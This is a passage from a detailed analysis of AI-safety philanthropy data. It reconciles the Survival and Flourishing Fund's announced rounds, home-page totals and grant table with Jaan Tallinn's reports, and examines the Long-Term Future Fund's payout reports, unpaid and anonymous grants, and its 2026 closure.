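That leaves a gap of about $8 million, almost a quarter of the headline total. If recipients claimed half of the unconfirmed pledges, the round paid about $31 million. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because recipients set their own targets and could count money that donors had already promised. This is a judgement about incentives that only SFF's payment records could confirm.

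Unclaimed pledges can also distort a series of yearly totals. AI Safety Camp told donors that SFF would hold any unclaimed money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. If so, a dollar that went unclaimed in the 2025 round could be recommended again in 2026, and adding the two announced totals would count it twice. For claimed pledges, recipients file after a quarter ends, and the earliest deadline was 31 December 2025, so nearly all the matching payments from the 2025 round must have gone out in 2026 or later.

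## SFF's yearly figures compared with its round totals

SFF also publishes a rounded total for each year on its home page. In two of the seven years, this total is far from the sum of the announced rounds. The table below compares the two. The home-page figures come from the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, and the grant table is the version of 16 November 2026. The last column adjusts the announced total by leaving out the $9.62 million that Lightspeed Grants recommended in 2023 and adding $16.61 million that SFF's Initiative Committee recommended in 2024.

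| Year | Home page | Announced rounds | Sum of the grant table | Announced rounds, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2M | $2.01M | $1.80M | $2.01M |
| 2020 | $5M | $5.45M | $5.43M | $5.45M |
| 2021 | $20M | $19.37M | $19.37M | $19.37M |
| 2022 | $16M | $18.06M | $18.22M | $18.06M |
| 2023 | $33M | $42.29M | $31.24M | $32.67M |
| 2024 | $41M | $23.96M | $40.57M | $40.57M |
| 2025 | $35M | $34.92M | $34.33M | $34.92M |
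| Total | $152M | $146.1M | $151.0M | $153.0M |

With those two changes, the announced totals round to the home-page figure in every year except 2021 and 2022, while the sums of the grant table do so in only three of the seven years. SFF therefore probably bases its yearly figures on its announcements rather than the grant table. The clearest case is 2025, when the announced $34.92 million rounds to the home page's $35 million and the table's $34.33 million rounds to $34 million.

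If that is right, the yearly figures have the same weaknesses as the announcements, because they include matching pledges at full value and Speculation Grants above the recommendations. The 2024 figure also suggests this. Without the $0.85 million of excess Speculation Grants, the total would be $39.7 million, which SFF would have rounded to $40 million.

SFF's heading describes the $152 million as gifts and grants it has "organized", a loose word that covers money at any stage. In the summary on Longterm Wiki, this becomes "distributed over $152 million", with "over $41 million" for 2024. "Distributed" is inaccurate because most of the fundraising deadlines for the 2025 matching pledges had not yet passed in February 2026. "Over $41 million" is inaccurate because the 2024 figure was rounded up from about $40.6 million.

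The 2026 Main Round adds $63.64 million, bringing the running total to about $216 million before any of that year's theme rounds. That round accounts for nearly 30% of all the money SFF has announced since 2019.

### 2023 and Lightspeed Grants

The two 2023 rounds totaled $42.29 million, more than $9 million above the home-page figure. Subtracting Lightspeed's $9.62 million closes the gap. SFF had good reason to leave that money out of its yearly total, because Lightspeed had its own Recommenders.

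The grant table treats Lightspeed differently again, including about $2.0 million of its awards and omitting about $7.6 million. Lightspeed made its awards in two tranches, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed both amounts for each recipient. Compared with that list, the grant table omits the whole first tranche. It includes the second tranche for organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, but not for the many individuals and small projects whose details SFF left to a later Lightspeed announcement.

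The grant to the LTFF itself is an example. Lightspeed recommended $197,659, including $69,600 in the first tranche, and SFF's Recommenders added $564,000, for a total of $761,659. SFF's table lists $692,000, which is roughly that total minus the first tranche.

For Orthogonal, an alignment research group, the table is badly wrong as a guide to what the group was due to receive. Orthogonal had $438,000 from Lightspeed's first tranche and $55,000 from its second, and a Speculator had separately approved $275,000. SFF's Recommenders put forward nothing. Under SFF's rule for that round, the Speculation Grant replaced the second tranche but not the first, so Orthogonal was due

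$438,000 + max($275,000, $55,000) = $713,000.

The table lists $55,000.

The $42.29 million figure is a better starting point than the home page's $33 million for estimating how much money reached AI safety in 2023, because it includes Lightspeed's grants. Most of that money came from the same donor, and leaving it out because another programme chose the recipients would understate the field's funding. But if an estimate already lists Lightspeed separately, using the larger figure would count those grants twice.

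### 2024 and the Initiative Committee

In 2024 the difference runs the other way. The two announced rounds came to $23.96 million, and the home page has $41 million.

The Initiative Committee's grants account for almost all of the missing $17 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* describes a small group that hosts discussions between Tallinn and SFF's two advisors, Andrew Critch, who co-developed the S-Process, and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer. Two to five anonymous voters can approve or reject each grant. The committee approaches people who might advance its priorities and offers them either general support or money for a specific project that it devised.

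The grant table's 28 lines for the committee in 2024 add up to $16.61 million. Adding the two rounds brings the total to $40.57 million, which rounds to the home page's $41 million. If SFF also counted Speculation Grants made outside the rounds, those grants came to at most about $0.9 million, since any more would have rounded the total up to $42 million.

These grants averaged about $593,000, compared with $248,000 in the main round. Besides the $4 million for Mila, the committee recommended $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and $1.2 million in two grants for an AI safety project at HitRecord, a media company. It also recommended $200,000 for the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, with the stated purpose "Unconditional gift".

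The round announcements leave out 41% of SFF's money for 2024, and nearly all of the money for some recipients. Lightcone Infrastructure received a recommendation of $513,500 in the main round, and the committee recommended another $1.92 million for it, including $200,000 for prototyping safety mechanisms for AI chips.

The table has no committee grants for 2025 or 2026. The committee may have stopped making them, or SFF may not have listed them yet, since it warns that recent recommendations can be missing. The home page's $35 million for 2025 equals the announced round alone, so in February 2026 SFF was not counting any committee grants for that year. This suggests that there were few or none, but the evidence is not strong because the same delay could affect both records.

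### The years that do not quite fit

SFF's home page lists $20 million for 2021, but the announcements and the grant table both give $19.37 million, matching to the thousand dollars. SFF may have rounded up.

The discrepancy for 2022 is larger. The home page gives $16 million, about $2 million less than either of the other counts. This could be because SFF counted some grants from the second round of 2022 as 2023 money. Moving between about $1.7 million and $2.3 million from 2022 to 2023 would bring the grant table into line with the home page in both years. A single grant of $2,179,000 to the Alignment Research Center, a technical research organisation, falls within that range.

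This explanation conflicts with the one for 2023. If Lightspeed accounts for the whole difference in 2023, that year's figure can't also include $2 million from 2022. The Lightspeed explanation is more likely, because the same way of counting also fits 2024 and 2025, whereas the dating explanation relies on the grant table, which does not fit 2025. But the Lightspeed explanation doesn't account for 2022. For that year, $18.1 million or $18.2 million is a better estimate than the home page's figure, since the grants behind those totals have named recipients.

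The 2019 figure is probably too low for a different reason. The announced total of $2.01 million covers only the fourth quarter, and the grant table lists another $880,000 for the third. The two add up to $2.89 million, which SFF would have rounded to $3 million. The amounts are small, but calculating growth from a 2019 base of $2 million overstates it by almost half.

### The grant table as a dataset

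By November 2026, the table on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page had almost 600 lines, and the recommendations in it totaled about $214 million. The table covers the S-Process and the Initiative Committee, so it excludes prizes, and it includes Speculation Grants only as part of the rounds that later absorbed them.

The table has no date column. Round names give the quarter in 2019, the half-year from 2020 to 2023, and only the year from 2024 on. The committee's grants also have only the year. A user can therefore total the grants by year of recommendation, but not by year of payment.

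SFF has not standardised grantees' names across rounds. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, appears as "Alpenglow Group Limited" in three rounds in 2021 and 2022, so a search for its current name misses $2.8 million. SFF also has separate entries for LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong site.

Removing duplicates automatically would be a mistake. FAR AI has two lines in the first round of 2023, for $2,028,000 and $1,063,000. In 2024, Jacob Lagerros has two identical lines, each for $100,000 with the same charity and purpose. SFF seems to have counted both in its yearly total, although they look like an error. Without one of them, the 2024 total would be $40.47 million, which would appear on the home page as $40 million instead of $41 million.

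Where a line has two funders, the amounts are listed in the same order as the names in the "Source" column, as SFF's 2023 announcement confirms. The table below shows the money that came from anyone other than Tallinn, according to that column.

| Round | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 and Q4 | SFF's donor-advised fund | $1.80M |
| 2020-H1 | SFF's donor-advised fund | $0.65M |
| 2020-H1 | Jed McCaleb | $0.25M |
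| 2020-H2 | SFF's donor-advised fund | $0.43M |
| 2020-H2 | Jed McCaleb | $0.25M |
| 2020-H2 | "SAF" | $0.22M |
| 2021-H1 | Jed McCaleb | $0.24M |
| 2021-H2 | The Casey and Family Foundation | $0.50M |
| 2021-H2 | Jed McCaleb | $0.25M |
| 2023-H2 | Future of Life Institute | $1.55M |
| 2024, flexHEGs round | Future of Life Institute | $1.00M |
| 2024, flexHEGs round | Blake Borgeson | $0.40M |
| 2026, Main Round | Dustin Moskovitz | $29.03M |

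SFF does not explain the label "SAF", which appears on a single grant to the University of Oxford.

Tallinn's money is also behind the lines for SFF's own donor-advised fund. SFF says it began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research groups, and that this money had come from Tallinn. If these lines are counted as his, he supplied about 97% of the table's total from 2019 through 2025. All the other funders together account for about $4.7 million over those seven years, less than a sixth of what Moskovitz provided in one round.

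Several of the smaller funders probably worked to fixed budgets. McCaleb's grants total exactly $250,000 in three of his four rounds. In the flexHEGs round, the Future of Life Institute's grants total exactly $1 million, and those of Borgeson, an entrepreneur, total exactly $400,000. If so, a change in a funder's total from one round to the next is not evidence that the funder thought better or worse of the applicants.

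Since 2026, some money from the same donors has also gone through Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-Process and plans four rounds a year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. The platform has since decided its first-round grants, but none of them appear in SFF's table. An estimate for 2026 based on that table alone will therefore leave them out, much as the home page leaves out Lightspeed in 2023.

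### Tallinn's own totals

Tallinn gives more than SFF's records show. In 2020 he made a public commitment for the next five years, which Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced together with a page on his giving policies. He then published an overview of each year's results the following spring. The yearly minimum depended on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency:

minimum for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of ether in that year.

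At a low of $718.11 in 2021, this came to $14.4 million. At a low of $2,100 in 2024, it came to $42 million.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports $22 million of "endpoint grants", which seems to mean grants to organizations that use the money themselves. SFF's table attributes $18.4 million to Tallinn for that year. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million, plus $2 million for administration and for software to support philanthropy. The table attributes $39.2 million to him for 2024.

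The gap was about $4 million in 2021 and $12 million in 2024. Most of it is presumably giving outside SFF. Tallinn wrote in his 2021 overview that the S-Process alone could not handle the sums his pledge would require if the price of ether held up. He also mentioned a large charitable project that he had not included and might report in a later year, so his yearly totals may not match when he gave the money. By his own count, he exceeded his 2024 pledge minimum by $9 million, but he would have missed it by almost $3 million if only the grants in SFF's table counted.

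Regrants make Tallinn's 2021 figure harder to interpret. He wrote that the $22 million included $1.9 million for organisations that give money away again, and named four, including the LTFF and its sister fund at EA Funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund. But SFF's table shows $2.79 million in recommendations from Tallinn to those two funds alone in 2021, so at least $0.9 million of what SFF recommended is missing from his count of regrants. He may have paid part of it in 2022, or he may already have removed some money he could trace to its final recipients. If he paid part of it late, less of his $22 million came from SFF's 2021 rounds than the table implies, and he gave more than $4 million outside them.

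### Choosing a yearly figure

The home page is good enough for a quick idea of the scale of SFF's activity, since its total for all seven years is within about 1% of the adjusted announcements. The adjusted announcements are better for comparing years because they count each year in nearly the same way and their composition is known. A total for the whole field would need Lightspeed's $9.62 million added back into 2023.

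Of these sources, only the grant table can be sorted by recipient, purpose or funder across all the years. Before using it for 2023, an estimator should add the missing Lightspeed grants from that year's announcement (about $7.6 million) and replace recommendations with Speculation Grants where the grants were larger (about $2.5 million more). For 2025, the second correction adds only $0.6 million.

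Tallinn's overviews are the right source for how much he gives, but adding them to SFF's totals would count most of the money twice.

None of these figures measures what recipients received in a calendar year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2024 main round in the second half of that year, before most of the money had gone out. In April 2025, Tallinn said he had made over $4 million in grants in the first quarter, not counting "2024 grants that were slow to disburse". Part of the $41 million for 2024 therefore reached recipients in 2025, and neither SFF nor Tallinn has published how much.

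## LTFF payout reports from 2017 to March 2024

The LTFF's payout reports are closer to a record of payments than SFF's lists are. The two reports that cover January 2022 to March 2024 separate money recommended from money paid out, but most earlier reports give a single total that could be either amount.

The table starts in 2018 because by mid-December 2017 the fund had made only one grant. Where a report has no recommended total, the table adds back any grants the managers listed as approved but not funded. It leaves out grants they passed to other funders. The last column includes corrections the managers made later.

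| Report | Period | Grants | Recommended | Paid or "distributed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | One round | 4 | – | $917,002 |
| November 2018 | One round | 5 | – | $95,500 |
| April 2019 | One round | 21 | $923,150 | $875,150 |
| August 2019 | One round | 13 | At least $575,697 | $415,697 |
| November 2019 | One round | 15 | – | $466,000 |
| Spring and September 2020 | Two rounds | – | – | About $0.9M |
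| November 2020 | One round and one extra grant | 11 | – | Up to $505,000 |
| May 2021 | Since November 2020 | 27 | – | $1,650,795 |
| July 2021 | Through July 2021 | 17 | $1,354,469 | $972,469 |
| December 2021 | August to December 2021 | 34 | About $2.18M | $2,081,577 |
| April 2023 | January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $13.0M | $12.16M |
| March 2024 | May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $6,290,550 | $5,363,105 |

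The last column adds up to about $26.4 million. Two-thirds of that comes from the last two reports, which explain the smallest share of their grants.

The figure for the first two rounds of 2020, about $0.9 million, is the LTFF's spending for the whole year minus the November round. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) puts the year's spending at $1.4 million, and its *November 2020* (2020) gives up to $505,000 for the November round. One of the spring grants was $100,000 to MIRI, which thanked the fund in its *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

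The summary lines at the top of each page are easy to copy but often slightly wrong. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists four grantees at the top, but its $95,500 total covers five grants. In the November 2019 report, Habryka (2019) gave a total of $466,000 at the top and $471,000 under the list, and the grants add up to $466,000. The two totals for December 2021 differ by $42,000.

The "payout date" in the reports is not a reliable guide to when grants were paid. For the April 2019 round it is 21 March, before the Long-Term Future Fund had posted the grants as recommendations. The report for January 2022 to April 2023 has a payout date of 1 April 2023, so anyone who sorted the reports by that field would put sixteen months of grants on a single day.

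The 2018 grants are also easy to misread because *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) lists the LTFF's grants together with those of its sister EA Meta Fund. Nick Beckstead chose that summer's grants for both funds, which together gave about $1.44 million. The LTFF gave $917,000 of this to four organisations. A summary of the Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018) wrongly says that the two funds gave $917,000 to five organisations.

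### From explained rounds to long summaries

The first complaints were about the fund's lack of communication. In 2018 a member of the effective altruism community asked publicly whether the fund had made any grants since December, and learned that it had not. Beckstead explained that Open Philanthropy could have made most of the grants he had in mind. The questioner then asked why the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the funds, had not foreseen this or corrected its public description of them.

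By 2019 a team of managers was choosing the grants, and its reports were far more detailed than the earlier ones. Each grant usually had a write-up by the manager who most favored it. Oliver Habryka, who wrote many of the longest, tried to give his real reasons even when he could have made a more defensible argument. In April 2019 he supported a $30,000 grant to Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, although he doubted that Turner's line of research would solve the main problems of AI alignment. He relied on the judgment of other researchers who liked the work, and wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant without it.

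The write-ups also revealed conflicts of interest. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) includes a $23,000 grant to someone living with the manager who recommended it. That manager disclosed the arrangement and added a second manager's opinion of the grantee. In the same report, Habryka very roughly estimated that the round was 25% less cost-effective than the previous one.

Long write-ups took a lot of time. In November 2019 Habryka published only short explanations, because restructuring, fundraising and a discussion of the fund's scope had taken up the managers' time. He planned to add more detail within weeks. Long write-ups returned in May 2021, some with calculations that a reader could check. Adam Gleave, another manager, estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would buy two to eight more productive hours a week from a doctoral student, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. He was very willing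 to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time and leaned against paying $200.

The lasting shift to shorter write-ups began with the report for late 2021. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues attributed this to a larger number of grants and limited manager time. They expected to write one sentence about most grants from then on and to save longer explanations for large or interesting ones. The Long-Term Future Fund still took more than seven months after the period ended to post the report, on 18 August 2022.

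The workload had grown, with applications averaging 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. Linch (2024), in *Animal Welfare Fund*, reported that this sister fund in EA Funds had also deliberately given public reports a lower priority so that its managers could spend the time on evaluations. Linch is Linchuan Zhang, who had by then joined EA Funds full-time and was trying to make regular reports possible again without taking up the other managers' time.

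Zhang was also the main author of the LTFF's report for May 2023 to March 2024. In the version that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes at length seven grants worth a total of $360,085 and lists another 122 in a table. The seven average about $51,000 and the others about $38,000. He warns that the highlighted grants are probably unrepresentative, so they are a poor sample for estimating what the fund's money bought.

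For most of the other grants, the only description is a sentence written by the applicant. Some of these are quite precise, but the entire stated purpose of one $40,000 grant is "Project support". The fund's own website has even less information, because it replaces the table with a link to the grant database and omits one of the seven highlighted write-ups.

Turner's later grants show how the explanations became sparser. When Habryka wrote up a new $220,000 stipend for Turner in 2023, he listed four earlier grants to Turner or his team and noted that only one had a public write-up. He left out the $30,000 grant from April 2019, although he had written about it himself.

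Readers still valued the reports. One commenter on the 2023 report, who mostly supported work on present-day poverty, wrote that the plain descriptions made AI safety spending seem less like a black box. Another reader asked for the split by cause and learned that the managers had no good breakdown but hoped to publish one. A third wanted a single place to search all grants and their evaluations. A year later the comments were mostly friendly. The only complaint about form was that the title seemed to describe payments in March 2024 alone, and the managers changed it.

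### Money recommended but not paid

In April 2019 the managers recommended $923,150 in grants and the fund distributed $875,150. The difference is two grants, of $20,000 and $28,000. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes the history of both.

The $20,000 grant was for work to prevent burnout among people in the field. It failed the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but the Centre for Effective Altruism rejected that too because it was outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor then paid for it. The $28,000 grant was for Harry Potter fan novels for olympiad winners. Another private donor funded it before the Centre had decided, so only the burnout grant failed a check.

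Both projects therefore got their money, and an estimator has to decide whether to count only what the LTFF spent, $875,150, or what all philanthropists spent on the projects in that round, $923,150. The $48,000 difference came from private donors and will be missing from any total built from funds' published records, unless those donors reported it.

Private money also replaced LTFF grants in other rounds. In August 2019 the managers recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, $10,000 for a researcher who then chose a different project, and a grant of unstated size for somebody who accepted money from another source. The fund paid none of these grants, which made up at least 28% of the money recommended in that round. According to its page, the applicants had all found other funding or changed their plans.

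*July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives a total of $982,469, which reflects only one of the report's two corrections. The managers had approved $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risks, but another donor covered $372,000 of this, so they cut their figure to $200,000. The total includes the lower figure. It also still includes a $10,000 grant for a competition to build better measures of happiness, which the recipient later declined. The fund therefore paid $972,469 in 17 grants.

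In late 2021 grantees withdrew from three approved grants worth $102,000. The managers referred two others, worth $110,000, to private funders because "independent study" and open-ended research can be hard to justify as a public benefit under charity law. The report still lists both referred grants, and its count of 34 grantees (32 listed and 2 withheld) must include them. The $2,081,577 total may also include their $110,000. In May 2021, by contrast, the 27 listed grants add up exactly to the total without the two that the managers had referred.

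#### January 2022 to April 2023

For this period, Bergal and colleagues reported $13.0 million in recommended grants and $12.16 million in payments, a gap of about $840,000, or 6.5%. Their report includes the unpaid $220,000 stipend for Turner and $501,000 for two grants that the managers had referred to other funders, which together could explain most of the gap.

If the $13.0 million includes the referred grants, these two items explain $721,000 of the gap. That leaves about $120,000, or between $70,000 and $170,000 given rounding in the totals. A few withdrawals and late transfers would easily explain the remainder. If the $13.0 million excludes the referrals, more than $600,000 of the gap is unexplained. The first reading seems more likely, since the managers probably referred grants they would have liked to fund.

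The $12.6 million at the top of the same page matches neither the amount paid nor the amount recommended. Adding the referrals to the amount paid gives $12.66 million, and subtracting them from the amount recommended gives about $12.5 million. The figure might come from a different date, but the page lists 327 grants with both $12.6 million and $12.16 million. The $12.16 million figure is better to use because the managers labelled it as paid.

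The managers also put about 40% of the grants above their threshold on hold, starting with the lowest-rated, because they did not know how much they could raise. The fund was still spending about $1 million a month in May 2023, so the hold seems to have begun after the period ended and probably explains little of the gap. It led to one of the sharper complaints under the report, from someone who had applied in late April, heard nothing about a hold and emailed twice without an answer. A manager apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

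#### May 2023 to March 2024

The gap widened in the next eleven months. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* $6,290,550 in recommended grants and $5,363,105 in payments, a difference of $927,445, or 15%. The managers had accepted 159 applications and the fund had paid 141 grants. If the 18 unpaid grants account for the whole difference, they averaged about $51,500, compared with $38,000 for paid grants.

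Zhang and colleagues gave only one cause, that they had referred "at least 2 grants" to other funders. They did not report amounts, how many grants failed legal checks, or how many applicants withdrew.

Slow payment is probably the largest part of the gap. The managers recommended an average of $572,000 a month, so the gap equals about seven weeks of recommendations. Checks, paperwork and a monthly transfer could easily take that long. The sister EA Infrastructure Fund had a similar gap at the same date. *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had accepted 49 applications and paid 41 grants, and that it had paid $1,386,854 of the $1,697,882 recommended. The two funds shared their administration, which was then leaving Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it. A common delay explains both gaps better than the coincidence of two sets of managers approving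 many unsuitable grants.

If so, most of the $927,445 was only delayed and would belong to the following period. An outsider cannot confirm this from the report because it does not identify the 18 applications.

### Money that the fund expected back

A payment can also overstate what a grant cost. The $1,650,795 in the May 2021 report includes two grants at full value, although the managers expected to get back up to $220,000 of that money.

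The larger grant was $200,000 for David Krueger's new AI safety laboratory at the University of Cambridge, with up to $120,000 returnable. The LTFF's managers thought SFF would probably want to support Krueger too, and they wanted to share the cost fairly. The two funds agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for Krueger would go to the LTFF instead.

Suppose that SFF then recommended $150,000 for the laboratory. The LTFF would take $120,000 of it and the laboratory would keep $30,000, bringing the laboratory's total from both funds to $230,000. Adding the $200,000 on the LTFF's list to the $150,000 on SFF's list would give $350,000. This double counting is harder to detect than with an ordinary regrant, because the LTFF's name need not appear in SFF's entry.

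The other returnable grant was $100,000 to Po-Shen Loh for an app to fight pandemics, and the managers thought all of it might be repaid. If both repayments arrived in full, the round's net cost was $1,430,795, 13% less than the published total. In their next two reports, the managers mentioned $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF and two large institutional grants, but no repayments. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, and a careful estimate would put the net cost between $1.43 million and $1.65 million.

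The same report's total leaves out a smaller sum, $26,500 that the managers had set aside for possible later use by one grantee.

Some grantees return unspent money without any such agreement. The fund granted a master's student at Stanford $40,680 for tuition, but the student finished a term early and did not need all of it. Zhang noted the saving but did not give its size. Small refunds like this would make the fund's real spending slightly lower than its payments in every period.

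### Grants without a public report

In 2019 the LTFF required all grantees to appear on its public list. When the managers withheld one applicant's name that August, they explained that they would have published it if the fund had paid the applicant. By May 2021 they could make anonymous grants or refer applicants who found public reporting difficult to a private donor. In July 2021 EA Funds made public reports optional for everyone.

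Each version of the policy affects the data differently. Under the early rule, an applicant who needed privacy had to find money elsewhere, so the LTFF's record doesn't include the grant. An anonymous grant is listed with its amount, date and purpose, so an analyst can still sort it by cause but can't check whether another funder supported the same person or whether two anonymous grants went to one grantee. A grant with no public report has none of these details and appears only as part of a total.

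From January 2022 to April 2023, the 52 grantees without a public report received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money paid. From May 2023 to March 2024, 13 such grantees received $529,819, or 10%. Another 25 grantees in that period chose to be anonymous, and Zhang and colleagues put their total at $790,251. Together, the two groups received 27% of the grants and about a quarter of the money in that period. The largest entry in the table, $275,000 for a platform for interpretability research (the study of how AI models work internally), went to an anonymous grantee.

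The 52 and the 38 are not comparable, although both could be called counts of "private" grants. The report for the earlier period also listed some anonymous grants, which the 52 do not include.

#### The argument over privacy

Managers and readers argued about this in the comments on the 2023 report. One reader saw reasons for privacy but asked whether the fund should ever require publication for accountability. A participant defended the policy, saying that people early in their careers might not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism before they had settled on a direction. A few applicants also work on subjects where the details could be dangerous, such as weaknesses in biosecurity. One manager thought it very important that some fund support such work without requiring a public report, but conceded that these cases were a small minority and said they did not excuse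 the rest.

One objection to the career argument in the same discussion was that almost all the grantees already belonged to the effective altruism community and were influenced by it, so most of those who asked for privacy were hiding an existing connection rather than avoiding one.

Several readers wanted privacy for small grants to junior people and more openness about large grants. A manager suggested letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants. A reader replied that this would change nothing as long as the fund had enough unrestricted money to pay for the private ones. The manager disagreed, pointing out that if 10% of spending were anonymous and the donors of 80% of the money restricted their gifts, half of the unrestricted money would go to anonymous grantees, and the donors who gave it might not like that.

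By 2024 Zhang had become slightly more sceptical, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity because a public funding source was a nuisance. He found this understandable for each person but thought it was bad for everyone's knowledge of the field. Another manager disagreed. Zhang then partly described one anonymous grant, $17,000 for research on the security of new biotechnology, so that donors could see what such grants were like. He wrote that about 10% of the fund's grants were anonymous, though the share in his own list is 18%.

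The hidden grants are probably not a random sample, which is the main problem for anyone measuring spending. When a reader asked why the 2024 list had so little AI policy work, a manager answered that the fund received few policy applications. He added that the connection with effective altruism made it difficult to publicise the fund's policy grants, and that its descriptions of them could have been clearer. An analyst who assumed that the hidden grants had the same mix of purposes as the published ones would probably underestimate spending on policy work.

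Unreported grants can be larger than the listed ones. The listed grants for late 2021 add up to $1,775,102, which leaves at least $306,000 of that period's total for the two grantees who asked for no report. They received an average of more than $150,000 each, compared with about $55,000 for the listed grants. In the two later periods, the unreported grants were closer to the usual size, at about $27,000 and $41,000.

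#### Whether the totals include them

The published totals seem to include the grants without public reports. Bergal and colleagues mentioned these 52 grants and then introduced their list for 2022 and early 2023 as "the rest of our grants", so the 52 are presumably among the 327.

For May 2023 to March 2024 the table allows a direct check:

| | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted grants | 7 | $360,085 |
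| Other listed grants | 122 | $4,629,407 |
| Grants without a public report | 13 | $529,819 |
| Sum | 142 | $5,519,311 |
| Published total paid | 141 | $5,363,105 |

Without the 13 unreported grants, the list would be 12 grants short of the published count. Including them puts it one grant and $156,000 (3%) above the published figures. The listed amounts may be full awards that the fund had only partly paid.

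The list has 25 anonymous grants, the same number Zhang and colleagues reported, but they total $1,008,613 instead of $790,251. Partial payments could explain this gap too, but not both gaps exactly, because the gap for the anonymous grants is larger than the gap for the whole list.

Eleven of the listed grants, worth $501,857, have award dates in April 2024, after the stated period. Without them, the count would be 131, ten short of the published figure, so the total probably includes most of them. Anyone who continues the series from the grant database can avoid counting up to half a million dollars twice by starting in May 2024 or removing those eleven grants.

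## The LTFF's record after March 2024

The LTFF's last detailed payout report ends in March 2024, and the fund seems not to have published another in the 28 months before it closed. Its managers kept asking for donations, and in late 2024 they argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year, but that appeal did not describe recent grants. Estimates for the period after March 2024 therefore have to rely on EA Funds' grant database and one lifetime total from August 2026.

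### The grant database

EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers the LTFF and its three sister funds. In April 2026 it listed 1,591 grants dated from 2017 to 2025. Users can sort the grants by funding date, fund, amount or grantee, and can download the full list for use in a spreadsheet. The front page doesn't show totals by fund or year, so users have to add up the LTFF's grants in the download to get a yearly figure.

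That sum would count what EA Funds describes as grants it has recommended, not payments. The label "funding date" could mean the date of approval or of transfer, and the dates seem to give only the quarter, such as the third quarter of 2023. Anyone who continues the series from the last payout report has to start with the second quarter of 2024 and remove that report's eleven April grants one by one, because quarterly dates don't separate April from May.

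The database omits grants without a public report, so readers can check a download against published totals after subtracting those grants. Zhang and colleagues' total for January 2022 to April 2023, without the 52 grantees who wanted no public report, is about 275 grants worth $10.75 million, and the database should have roughly that for those sixteen months. The same subtraction for May 2023 to March 2024 gives 128 grants worth $4.83 million. The download's sum could be slightly larger, since the database may include approved grants that the fund never paid, but a much smaller sum would suggest that entries are missing. For later years, adding about 12% to the public sum would account for the private grants, if their share of the money stayed the same.

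The April 2026 version of the data had no grants dated 2026, although the LTFF was still open. EA Funds probably adds grants some months late, so a drop in the most recent quarters of any download may only reflect that delay.

### What the lifetime total implies

When EA Funds announced the LTFF's successor, it reported that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The payout reports account for about $26.4 million of payments through March 2024, which leaves about $8.6 million for April 2024 to August 2026.

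The number of grants is consistent with this. The payout reports list about 615 paid grants, excluding the two 2020 rounds that have no count, which leaves roughly 200 for the later period. Those grants would average about $43,000, close to the $38,000 average for the preceding eleven months.

The weak point is that EA Funds does not define the $35 million. It may be money paid or money recommended, and it may or may not include the private grants. The result changes a good deal with the definition:

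| What the $35M counts | Amount through March 2024 | Left for April 2024 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | $26.4M | $8.6M |
| All recommendations | $28.9M | $6.1M |
| Payments for public grants only | $24.2M | $10.8M, or about $12M with private grants |
| Recommendations for public grants only | $26.6M | $8.4M, or about $9.3M with private grants |

The last two rows assume that private grants stayed at a tenth of the money.

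The fund's spending slowed on all four definitions. It had paid about $488,000 a month from May 2023 to March 2024. The simple estimate of $8.6 million comes to about $304,000 a month, and even the highest estimate, $12 million, comes to $424,000. However, if EA Funds took its lifetime total from a database without any 2026 grants, the money would cover 21 months instead of 28, and the highest estimate would show no slowdown.

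The yearly figures are rough estimates that assume the money was spread evenly over the months. The 2024 row includes about $1.5 million for January to March, based on the monthly rate in the last payout report.

| Year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.4M | $4.2M | $5.3M |
| 2025 | $2.6M | $3.6M | $5.1M |
| 2026, to 11 August | $1.6M | $2.2M | $3.1M |

The even spread is an assumption, made only because nothing better was available. The total for the whole period is somewhat reliable, but there is very little reason to trust the differences between years, and a careful sum of the database should replace them.

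### Why the fund closed

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure on 11 August 2026, after its managers decided to step back. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the launch of the fund's successor. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* and warned that his colleagues might disagree with parts of it.

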